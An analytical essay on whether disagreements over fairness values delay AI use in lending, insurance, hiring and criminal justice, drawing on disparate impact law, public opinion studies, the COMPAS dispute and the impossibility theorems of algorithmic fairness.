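# Do disagreements about values slow the use of AI in banking, insurance, hiring and criminal justice?

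## What would it mean for a value disagreement to hold up AI?

A lender and a civil rights group had the same test results for an AI model. It turned down Black loan applicants more often than others, and a version with a smaller gap scored slightly lower on accuracy. After three years, the two still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender has to give up for a smaller gap, and so about which model it may use.

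Banks, insurers, employers and courts make consequential decisions, which affect a person's credit, insurance, job, liberty or similar interest. Statistical formulas have informed some of these decisions for decades. Machine-learning models, which derive rules from past cases, now inform many more, and firms have recently added AI agents, programs built on language models that work through a task in several steps. Some systems spread quickly, while institutions delayed, narrowed or dropped others. One explanation is that people disagree about what makes a decision fair or accountable, and that better technology cannot settle the disagreement. If that is right, the pace of AI in these fields depends less on engineers than on courts, legislatures and regulators. The explanation is plausible but easy to overstate, because a stalled system usually has several problems at once.

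### Using AI and letting it decide

Deployment means using an AI system in an institution's real decisions, rather than only building, testing or piloting it. Decision authority is how much of the decision the system makes. It may inform a person, recommend an outcome, decide subject to a person's review, or decide alone. A bank can deploy AI in every department while people still make all the decisions.

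British finance comes close to that. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave, surveyed the firms they regulate for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that about 80% had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, but that only about 100 firms had completed the whole questionnaire. The trade publication CIO Dive cites figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and 93% of those give them autonomy. The samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the word "autonomy", which can cover anything from fetching a document unprompted to refusing a mortgage. The trend is clearer than the current level of autonomy. The FCA's *The Mills Review*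 describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

Limits on AI's authority to make decisions are, on their own, weak evidence of a dispute over values. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, 凤凰网 reports, although selling a bond too early does not lead to accusations of racial bias. Their caution has other sources, so the 2% is not a measure of moral controversy.

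### Value disagreements and their lookalikes

A value disagreement is a dispute that would remain even if all parties agreed on what the system does and how accurate it is, including its error rates for every group.

Disputes over AI are often about facts rather than values. For example, if one side believes that a hiring test screens out older applicants and the other believes that it does not, counting the applicants it screens out by age would settle the matter. The essay *What Do We Want From AI?* in Issues in Science and Technology offers a practical way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart. People's views of a new technology may change quickly as they learn about it, while the values behind those views tend to stay the same, so an objection that disappears when people get better information was probably factual.

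Doubt that a tool works can hold up its use without any disagreement about values. For example, a manager who thinks an interview score predicts nothing can reject it without considering fairness. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, says the first question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. If a tool fails that test, people have little reason to argue about values.

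Conflicts of interest are harder to spot because people seldom announce them. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report by the law firm that tested the opening example's model as a neutral monitor, gives a commercial reason for the lender's position, which is that Upstart relies on capital from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. Suppose someone compensated the lender for every dollar that a fairer model would lose. The lender's objection to that model would be about money if it then disappeared, and about values if the lender still insisted that each applicant deserves the most accurate prediction available.

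People with the same values can face legal uncertainty, because they may agree on what would be right and still not know what a court will order.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the three-step test

Much of the American dispute involves two legal ideas. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A credit model that used race, or a close proxy for race, as an input would be an obvious case. A proxy is a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated, but correlation alone does not make it a close proxy. Relman Colfax found variables in Upstart's model that were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older. The firm did not class them as close proxies for age, because it found no evidence that their usefulness to the model came solely or largely from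 their link to age.

Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than another, whatever the intent. The idea entered US employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements kept out Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. A claim of this kind proceeds in three steps:

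1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice, such as the use of a model, causes a disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The employer or lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. In employment law the practice must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another model or practice that meets the same need with a smaller gap between groups, and, in employment law, that the employer refuses to adopt it.

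A model with a large gap in outcomes between groups may be lawful, and a useful model may be unlawful if a fairer one would serve the same purpose.

The adverse impact ratio measures the harm by dividing one group's rate of favourable decisions by the comparison group's rate. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in the comparison group and 51 of 100 in the other. The ratio is 0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85. That passes a threshold of 0.80, the EEOC's old "four-fifths" rule of thumb, but fails the 0.90 that Relman Colfax recommended for lending. To reach 0.90, the lender would have to approve 54 people in the second group, three more than it does now. Both camps can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about where to set the threshold.

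A failing ratio also does not prove a violation. Under the monitor's method, it triggered a search for an alternative only if the gap was also statistically significant. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of nine approvals is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 10,000 in each group, the same approval rates would give a gap of about 13 standard errors, which chance could not plausibly explain.

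### Why the borders blur

Value disputes tend to reach firms as legal uncertainty, and the fight over disparate impact is the clearest case. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argued that the Civil Rights Act's employment title guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. One of its examples is New Haven's fire department, where white candidates did better than others on a promotion exam. Keeping the results risked a disparate impact claim, while throwing them out meant denying people promotion because of the racial pattern. The city threw them out, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Burrows takes the opposite view of the doctrine, arguing that it protects qualified people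 of every background from barriers that have nothing to do with the work. The two sides could agree on every exam score and still disagree about the doctrine.

For employers and lenders, the disagreement about values takes the form of rules that may not last. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether courts will agree. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the change does not affect disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act or state law. In hiring, the EEOC has proposed to rescind the 1978 guidelines that employers use to check their tests, yet the experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR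 in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise companies to keep checking. A general counsel who blocks a hiring tool in these conditions will give "legal risk" as the reason, and a survey will record it that way. Whether a value disagreement caused the delay depends on where the legal uncertainty came from. It did if the uncertainty would disappear once everyone agreed on the norm, but not if the uncertainty comes from loose drafting or a question that no court has reached.

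Facts and values are also mixed together inside the models. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour 2024) shows why we shouldn't simply assume that fairness reduces accuracy and that choosing between them is a choice of values. Let L(h) be the error of a model h on past data, and let h\* be the model with the smallest error. A model counts as accurate if L(h) ≤ L(h\*) + ε, where ε is a small allowance. Usually many models qualify, and they can differ a good deal in how they treat different groups. If one of them also meets the fairness requirement, people with opposed values can all accept it with almost no loss of accuracy. They face a real conflict over the model only when no accurate model meets the requirement.

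A great deal then hangs on ε. Say that the best model errs in 10.0% of cases and a fairer one in 10.3%. With an allowance of half a percentage point the fairer model counts as equally good, and with an allowance of a tenth of a point it does not. Data can show how much a measured difference is likely to matter in practice, but someone still has to decide how much loss is tolerable, and for whose sake. The quarrel between Upstart and its monitor was of this type, half statistics and half principle. Relman Colfax concluded that there is no single right answer, while warning that a lender who insists on exactly equal performance would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model. (People also dispute which measure of fairness the requirement should use, and some of the measures conflict.)

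### Obstacles and bottlenecks

A value disagreement is the bottleneck for an AI system if resolving it would speed deployment while removing other constraints would not. A disagreement can be real, loud and expensive without meeting that test. Development economics uses a similar idea. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani look for the "most binding" constraint on a country's growth, the one whose relief would yield the most. They insist that which constraint is most binding always depends on the others. Ghana had too little schooling and greatly expanded it after 1970, but income per head stagnated, presumably because another constraint was binding.

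Harvard's Growth Lab notes that a binding constraint is usually scarce and therefore expensive. This suggests looking at what institutions pay for when they adopt AI. If disputes over values are the binding constraint, spending should go to legal opinions, bias audits and talks with regulators. If it goes mostly to engineers and data cleaning, the main obstacle is probably something else.

Five main causes other than a disagreement about values might hold up AI. The model may not be good enough. It may work but cost more to install and supervise than it saves. The institution may lack people with the skills to check it. In the British survey, only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of the AI systems they buy from outside suppliers, which suggests that some lack these skills. The data may be missing or may cover the wrong people. Or the firm may fear liability for undisputed errors,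 such as a payment sent to the wrong account. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes two public-sector projects, one that screened people by body measurements and one that looked for signs of risk in speech, in which the model was seldom the central problem. The obstacles included approvals, limited data, coordination and too little capacity to refer people onward. In one project, the team held back a working model because its training data covered too few of the settings in which it would be used. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but they show that a system can stall without any apparent disagreement about values.

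Three observations would help to separate a value disagreement from these rivals.

| Observation | If a value disagreement is the bottleneck | If something else is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One institution has a contested use of AI and an uncontested one | The uncontested use goes ahead and the contested one stalls | Both stall, or both go ahead |
| A regulator or court relaxes the disputed rule | Institutions soon start the stalled use | Little changes |
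| A clearly more accurate model arrives | The contested use stays where it was | Institutions adopt it |

Comparing two uses of AI inside one institution helps because budget, staff and computer systems are roughly the same for both. But contested uses also tend to carry more liability and may be harder to do well, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also has to cover both whether a system is deployed and whether it is allowed to make decisions, since a bank may run the contested system but not let it decide.

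Relaxing a rule is closer to an experiment, and the American changes of 2026 provide several examples. Even so, if use then surges, the reason might be only that the old rule was costly to comply with. If use doesn't rise, firms may be expecting the next administration to bring the rule back, in which case the disagreement is still slowing adoption. Improvements in accuracy can also be hard to interpret, because a better model sometimes narrows the gap between groups as well, and the dispute then fades. The informative cases are those where accuracy improves and the gap stays.

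All three observations can also mislead when two constraints are each enough to stop a system. A lender with poor data and a contested rule will still not use the system if only the rule is relaxed or only the data is cleaned. By the strict definition, neither constraint is the bottleneck, although both must be removed.

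## What do people disagree about, and can a more accurate model settle it?

Most polls about AI include no information about how well the system works, so their results cannot separate disagreements about values from doubts that the technology works. Experiments in which respondents learn how well the system works before giving their opinion provide better evidence. The polls are still useful because they measure the opposition that a bank or legislature faces.

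### Polls on hiring, lending and parole

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, 72% of whom had used at least one major AI tool. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on a hire, a loan or a parole application without supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involvement, while 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole.

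A YouGov poll of 1,126 US citizens in June 2026 found similar opposition to AI decisions on hiring but less on loans. Some 55% definitely would not let AI decide without human review whether they got a job, but 25% definitely or probably would let it decide on their mortgage or loan, more than twice the Rutgers figure. The likeliest reason for the difference is that Rutgers offered a middle option, AI that assists, which many people who would tolerate an automated loan decision prefer. Rutgers did not ask about insurance or sentencing, and its closest question to either was about parole.

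Some of this opposition is about competence. In Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), Americans chose errors most often (45%) when asked for the biggest risks of financial companies using AI, ahead of job losses (41%) and weaker data security (36%). Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI makes worse hiring recommendations than people do was essentially unchanged, so an objection can persist without being about values.

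An older survey, Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward algorithmic decision-making* (2018), described four real kinds of tool to US adults and asked separately whether each would work, whether it would be fair and whether it was acceptable. Majorities called all four unacceptable, from 56% for a parole risk score to 68% for a "personal finance score" that draws on many kinds of personal data. For three of the tools, about as many people expected the tool to work as thought it fair. For the finance score, 54% thought it would identify good customers but 32% thought it fair, so at least 22% believed it would work and was unfair. A poll without an experiment can't count disagreements about values much more directly than this.

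When Pew asked people why they rejected the parole score, 26% said that every person or case is different, 25% said that people can change or that the program might have the wrong information, and 12% said that a human should be involved. Only 9% mentioned bias or profiling. Black respondents were the most likely to call the parole score unfair (61%, against 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents), but they were also more likely than white respondents to call the finance score fair (45% against 25%).

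### What people choose when the facts are given

The simplest way to test whether accuracy would settle a disagreement is to ask people to assume the AI is more accurate. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would then rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted the human alone. The 81% may believe that two readers catch more than one, which is a factual belief and often a reasonable one. The 14% are harder to explain that way, because they would give up accuracy to have a person read the scan.

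*Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2026) studied jobs rather than single decisions, and separated objections that fade as technology improves from those that persist regardless. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports the study's main result that Americans accepted full automation for about 30% of 940 occupations with AI as it stood, and for 58% when they imagined AI that did the work better and more cheaply. The prospect of better AI therefore removed many objections, but not all. According to Harvard's D3, outright rejection is confined to a small set of jobs such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These results apply only loosely to loans and parole, because people who accept the automation of a clerk's job may not accept an automated refusal.

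Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between paired decision-makers, in either pretrial release or bank lending. Participants saw how much crime or how many unpaid loans each decision-maker's mistakes led to, and what percentage of white people and of minorities it wrongly jailed or refused a loan. Some pairs had one human and one algorithm, with performance figures drawn from the same ranges.

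Respondents preferred the human to the algorithm by 7.6 percentage points in the release scenario (about 54 to 46) and by 4.3 points in the loan scenario (about 52 to 48). A majority would have chosen the algorithm if its crime rate had been eight points lower than the human's. This modest preference for the human partly reflected factual beliefs about algorithms. In the release scenario, people who believed that algorithms are both fairer and more effective in the real world picked the algorithm 56% of the time, and people who believed the reverse picked the human 63% of the time. Both groups had been shown the actual figures, so some respondents evidently did not take them at face value.

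The respondents also gave little weight to equality between groups. In the release scenario, closing a 20-point gap between the two groups' rates of wrongful jailing was worth about as much to them as cutting both rates by three points. Yet about a quarter named fairness as their top priority when asked directly, so people endorse fairness more readily than they make sacrifices for it. The survey was flawed in that respondents had to work out the gap by subtraction, but those who took longer over it and those with degrees gave the gap just as little weight.

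*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) found much deeper division. Its 1,975 participants chose between an "equal treatment" algorithm, which ignored protected characteristics, and a less accurate "equal impact" algorithm, which narrowed the gap between groups. The scenarios covered lending, insurance and health care. Overall, 54.8% chose equal impact in lending and 53.9% in insurance, but the probability of choosing it was 66% for Democrats and 33% for Republicans. In a follow-up, 594 people passed comprehension questions and then saw how many qualified men and women out of every 100 each lender would wrongly refuse. They split 66% to 34%. Both camps had the same facts, so this is strictly a disagreement about values.

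Party mattered much more in Mourali and colleagues' study than in Bansak and Paulson's, where respondents ranked the measures in much the same order whatever their politics. The most likely reason is that Bansak and Paulson showed people only results, while Mourali and colleagues also told them how each algorithm handled groups. If so, Americans disagree less about outcomes than about whether a lender may adjust a model to get them, which is also the dispute between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Two other studies are consistent with this explanation. In *Learning to be Fair*, a 2021 poll about giving defendants free rides to court, respondents weighed the number of court appearances against an even spread of rides between Black and white residents. Opinions varied widely within each party, but the two parties' averages were close. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative,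 and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), respondents rated algorithms labelled fair above both discriminatory and "affirmative" ones.

In the first Mourali experiment, the probability of choosing equal impact was 65% when it reduced accuracy by five points and 39% when it reduced accuracy by 20. Republicans were indifferent at five points, and Democrats no longer favored it at 20. The larger loss reduced support by about the same amount in both parties, so the gap between them stayed about as wide. A better model that cut the loss to a point or two would persuade more people in both parties to choose equal impact, but the parties would probably remain about as far apart, perhaps because some people object to the adjustment itself.

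People also favour different definitions of fairness in different settings. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked members of the public to compare three definitions in a lending decision. They tended to prefer "calibrated fairness", which divides the money among applicants in proportion to how likely they are to repay. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) found a preference for equal overall accuracy in every group for a tool that US transplant centres might use in placing kidneys. A regulator who wanted to adopt the public's definition of fairness would have to ask again for each use. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, fairness is popular as a general idea, and the fierce arguments start over particular cases.

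These are all answers to hypothetical questions. The UK's Behavioural Insights Team tested something closer to a real decision by letting spectators set how much money two "bankers" received. Spectators took twice as much away from banks whose loan algorithms used information that could imply a person's sex or ethnicity, such as a postcode.

### The COMPAS dispute

In the best-known dispute over an algorithm's fairness, both sides accepted the numbers. The dispute was about COMPAS, a risk assessment tool sold to American courts by a company then called Northpointe. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

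Northpointe replied that defendants with the same rating were equally likely to be arrested later, whatever their race. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this. Among those rated medium or high risk, police later arrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants.

Neither side had its sums wrong. ProPublica started from people who stayed out of trouble and asked how often the tool had branded them dangerous. Northpointe started from people whom the tool had branded dangerous and asked how often it was right. Scholars have argued ever since about which question matters more, but as Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes, the debate mattered little to the public, for whom ProPublica's disparities seemed to speak for themselves. (Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton and co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning.)

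### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Two mathematical results soon showed that the conflict did not come from a defect in COMPAS. The easier one to follow is Alexandra Chouldechova's, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). It concerns any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged, and it needs four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, here the share of the group whom the police arrest again.
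- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom the police do arrest again. Northpointe's defence rested on this number.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people arrested again whom the tool had failed to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not arrested again whom the tool had flagged anyway. This was ProPublica's number.

The four are tied together:

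FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Out of N people, the police arrest Np again, and the tool correctly flags Np(1−FNR) of them. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so the tool mistakenly flags Np(1−FNR) × (1−PPV)/PPV people. Dividing this number by the N(1−p) people the police do not arrest again gives the false positive rate.

Now take two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In the first group the false positive rate is 1 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 30%. In the second it is 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.7, or about 13%. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

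| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Flags that prove right | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups, but among people who will stay out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. Nobody has biased the tool. Group A gets more flags, so it also gets more mistaken ones, and these are spread over fewer people who will stay out of trouble.

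Suppose a court required equal false positive rates by raising group B's to 30% while keeping its false negative rate at 30%. The tool would then correctly flag 210 people in group B and wrongly flag another 210, so a flag would be right half the time in group B, compared with 70% of the time in group A. Northpointe would then have good grounds to complain about this difference.

In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the false negative rates were 28% and 48%, and the PPVs were 63% and 59%. With these inputs, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's counts within rounding.

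Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a broader result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017), which covers scores on a scale as well as yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions for a fair score. It should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, the police go on to arrest 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6. The people who will be arrested should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who will not.

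If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p, the share of people who are arrested again. Let x be the average score of people who are not arrested again and y the average score of people who are. Then (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1−p) × (1−y). If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that everyone who will be arrested again scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. So the three conditions (calibration, equal x and equal y) are compatible only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

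The same conflict arises in lending, where it also raises a legal problem. Mourali and colleagues work through an example with 20 loan applicants. A bank that lends to anyone with at least a 55% chance of repaying misjudges six of them, and it approves 83% of the good borrowers in one group but only 60% in the other. Lowering the cut-off to 30% for everyone raises the second group's rate to 80% but increases the errors to nine. Lowering it only for the disadvantaged group results in seven errors. The fix that adds the fewest errors is therefore to hold the two groups to different standards, which is what disparate treatment law is meant to prevent.

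*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between accuracy and different measures of fairness must take the form of a weighted sum. When the paper applies this approach to COMPAS, the verdict on the tool changes with the weights. The theorem doesn't determine those weights, which are what people were arguing about in the first place.

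### What greater accuracy changes

Perfect prediction would end this particular conflict, because there would be no false positives to distribute between the groups. The effect of a more accurate but still imperfect tool depends on which mistakes it stops making. The figures below use the same two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| Tool | PPV | FNR | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
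| Original | 70% | 30% | 30.0% | 12.9% | 17 points |
| Misses fewer people | 70% | 10% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 22 points |
| Misses fewer and gives fewer false alarms | 90% | 10% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 6 points |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second tool is more accurate than the original, classifying 757 of every 1,000 people correctly in group A, up from 700, and 854 in group B, up from 820. But it also widens the gap in false positive rates, because it finds more future arrests by flagging more people, and 30% of its flags are still wrong. Under a rule against unequal false positive rates, the vendor would be worse off with the more accurate tool.

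The third tool narrows the gap in false positive rates to six points and reduces the number of people mistakenly flagged in group A from 150 to 50 per 1,000. That is a large gain for anyone who cares about how many people are wronged. But as long as PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, group A's false positive rate is 2.3 times group B's, whether the tool is mediocre or excellent, because the ratio depends only on the base rates. ProPublica's headline finding was a ratio of about two, so a reporter could report a similar disparity for the third tool.

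How accurate models can become is uncertain. Whether someone is arrested next year depends partly on events that have not happened yet, such as losing a job or encountering a police patrol, so no model can find them in a person's file. The accuracy of credit default predictions probably has a ceiling too, since default also depends on future luck. A test of whether a candidate can write working code has more room to improve, because the skill already exists when the employer measures it.

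### What accuracy leaves alone

A tool can predict its target perfectly when the target is the wrong one. COMPAS scores are checked against arrests, which don't match crimes exactly. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police catch three-quarters of the offenders in one neighbourhood and half in the other. A flawless predictor of arrest would flag 300 people in the first and 200 in the second. It would satisfy every fairness measure in the last section, yet using it to decide whom to jail would send 50% more people to jail from the first neighbourhood for the same conduct. Fazelpour describes a real case in health care, where a tool used what patients had cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. Better records can narrow the gap between a target and what people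 care about, but they can't settle what people should care about. For example, a parole board and the public have to decide whether the board should worry about any new offence or only about violence.

The most common objection to parole scores in Pew's survey was that they judge a person by what other people did. One respondent said the tool seemed to decide "a person's future based on another person's choices". A more accurate tool would still draw its inferences from other people. Narayanan argues that jailing someone because of a prediction punishes a crime before it happens, and that one can object that this fails to treat the person as an agent who might choose otherwise. That objection would apply to COMPAS even if the tool had shown no racial gap.

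Even people who accept detaining defendants on the basis of a forecast have to decide how high the risk must be. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents dreaded jail so much that, by the researchers' reckoning, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify holding someone before trial, and no existing tool could identify defendants who posed it. A much more accurate tool might find a few people above that threshold, but someone would still have to decide where to set it.

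A more accurate model would not settle disagreements about explanation and accountability. The most accurate model may be one that nobody can explain, and a refused applicant may want reasons more than a slightly lower chance of error. A better model would harm fewer people, but those people would still need someone to complain to. Narayanan thinks the lack of appeals and explanations has done more harm in many cases than statistical bias. In the Netherlands, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud used flawed data to accuse people and gave them no way to appeal, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Institutions resist providing appeals and explanations because these require staff, and they automated in large part to save on staff. He writes that vendors tend to promise full automation and then, when errors arise, point to fine print that makes a human responsible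 for the final decision.

### Is the algorithm the wrong place to look?

Fazelpour and Narayanan both think that the mathematics has received too much attention, but for different reasons. Fazelpour accepts the theorems but denies that a trade-off between two properties of a model is automatically a trade-off between two things people value. The conflict may come from a badly chosen target. It may disappear once a human expert works with the model, because the two can correct each other's mistakes. It may also look different over time. A lender that equalises approvals by making loans people cannot repay will damage their credit records, which may widen the gap it meant to close.

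The neighbourhood example supports Fazelpour's point about the target. If people in both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate, a tool trained on offences instead of arrests would face equal base rates, and the impossibility results would no longer apply. The racial gap would be a flaw in the data, and fixing it would make the tool both more accurate and fairer. But this works only where the true base rates are equal. In lending they often are not, because income and savings differ between groups for reasons that include past discrimination, and a default still counts as a default when its causes are unjust. Courts also have no record of undetected crimes to train a tool on. Fazelpour grants that value tensions remain after all the repairs, and that a broader view exposes new ones. His argument is best read as a case for checking whether the conflict is real before arguing about values.

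Adopting a machine-learning model can draw an institution into a dispute over values that its human procedure had let it avoid for decades. Fazelpour notes that organisations often leave a phrase like "good applicant" vague on purpose, so that people with different ideas of merit can sit on the same committee. Narayanan makes a similar point, citing the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials seldom agree on values in advance but agree on particular policies, each for their own reasons. A machine-learning model needs a stated goal before anyone can train it, so a hiring panel that has never settled whether it prizes experience or promise must now do so in writing.

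Narayanan himself argues that fairness is a property of the whole arrangement of rules, staff, software and appeals that produces a decision, and that an algorithm alone cannot have it. He says a score's statistics have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He has good evidence from hiring. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists gave one video-interview product the same clip with a bookshelf added to the background, the candidate's score rose sharply. Such a tool could still pass an audit for bias between men and women.

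The reasons people gave Pew also fit his argument. Only 9% of those who rejected parole scores mentioned bias, which suggests that it wasn't their main objection. Removing a racial gap from COMPAS would not have changed most opponents' minds.

The charge of a category error is weaker where software makes the decision than where it informs one. When a judge reads a score, weighs it and often departs from it, the tool's false positive rate is a poor guide to who goes to jail. But when a lender's system approves and refuses applicants by itself, the 150 people wrongly flagged in group A are all refused loans. The charge therefore loses force as institutions let software decide more cases by itself. Narayanan and his co-authors have themselves called unequal error rates a meaningful warning sign, provided that nobody treats equality as a constraint to satisfy.

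Narayanan is more convincing about who should settle the disagreements that remain. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in some neighbourhoods, and reporters found that these covered more than double the share of white residents that they did of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. That choice is unfair under some definitions of fairness and acceptable under others, but the definitions don't settle how far a retailer must go to make up for a history of segregation. Narayanan argues that democratic politics should decide this, and that a criterion the public rejects will meet fierce resistance however well a philosopher defends it.

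## How does a disagreement become a delay?

Legislatures often respond to a dispute over fairness by passing a law that leaves it unresolved. Members who disagree about what lenders owe to disadvantaged applicants can still vote together against "unfair" discrimination, because they read the word differently. A more precise bill would lose some of their votes. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the more concrete a proposed AI rule is, the more it exposes tensions between the values its drafters hoped to serve.

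### From a vague word to an idle model

Suppose the lender whose model had an adverse impact ratio of 0.85 operates in a state that forbids "unfair" gaps in lending and tells a regulator to work out the details. A threshold of 0.80 would clear the model and anger civil rights groups, while 0.90 would fail it and anger lenders. Any threshold would favor one side of a dispute that the legislature avoided, and the other side may sue. The regulator's easiest course is to publish general principles, invite comments and put off setting a threshold.

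In 2021, Colorado banned unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms and left its insurance commissioner to write the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private firms build or use AI, and identified uncertainty over definitions as a core challenge.

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems such as credit scoring and hiring tools. The European Commission proposed postponing those duties because the technical standards and guidelines were unfinished, according to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026). The postponement became law in July 2026, and the duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Disputed values probably explain only part of the delay, since standards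 committees are slow even on uncontroversial matters.

The dispute then reaches the lender's own staff. Banks put new models through model risk management, their procedures for validating, approving and monitoring quantitative models. A validator can confirm the error rates and check the data, but can't certify that a model is fair until someone defines "fair". The bank's lawyers can call the model defensible, which is weaker than calling it lawful. The people who approve the model would share the blame for a lawsuit and get little credit for extra profit, so they have reason to ask for more tests or a smaller project. The lender may then wait for the regulator's number or narrow the model's role, for example by letting it approve applicants on its own but sending every refusal to a person.

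Staff also present ethical concerns as legal ones. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, found that employees who want more work on fairness often cite regulatory risk to win support. It also found that this works especially well in organisations with established legal and compliance departments, such as banks and insurers.

A legislature can write a number into the law, a regulator can promise not to act against lenders above 0.80, and a bank can accept the risk. A vague law stalls a project only if none of these things happens.

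### Hearings, lawsuits, campaigns and refusals

Public bodies are easier to delay than companies. A private employer can buy a hiring tool on one manager's signature, but a police department or benefits agency may need a public notice, a hearing and a vote. Opponents can use each of these steps to object and seek a postponement. They can succeed by persuading enough uncomfortable members of a council or board, without showing that the system is inaccurate.

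Skipping these steps can give opponents grounds to sue. Arkansas introduced a formula to set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public health programme for those with low incomes. People with chronic disabilities lost hours, and no official could tell one of them why. The people who sued wanted human assessment back, but a state court struck down the formula on procedural grounds, because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change. The state then dropped the formula, three years after introducing it.

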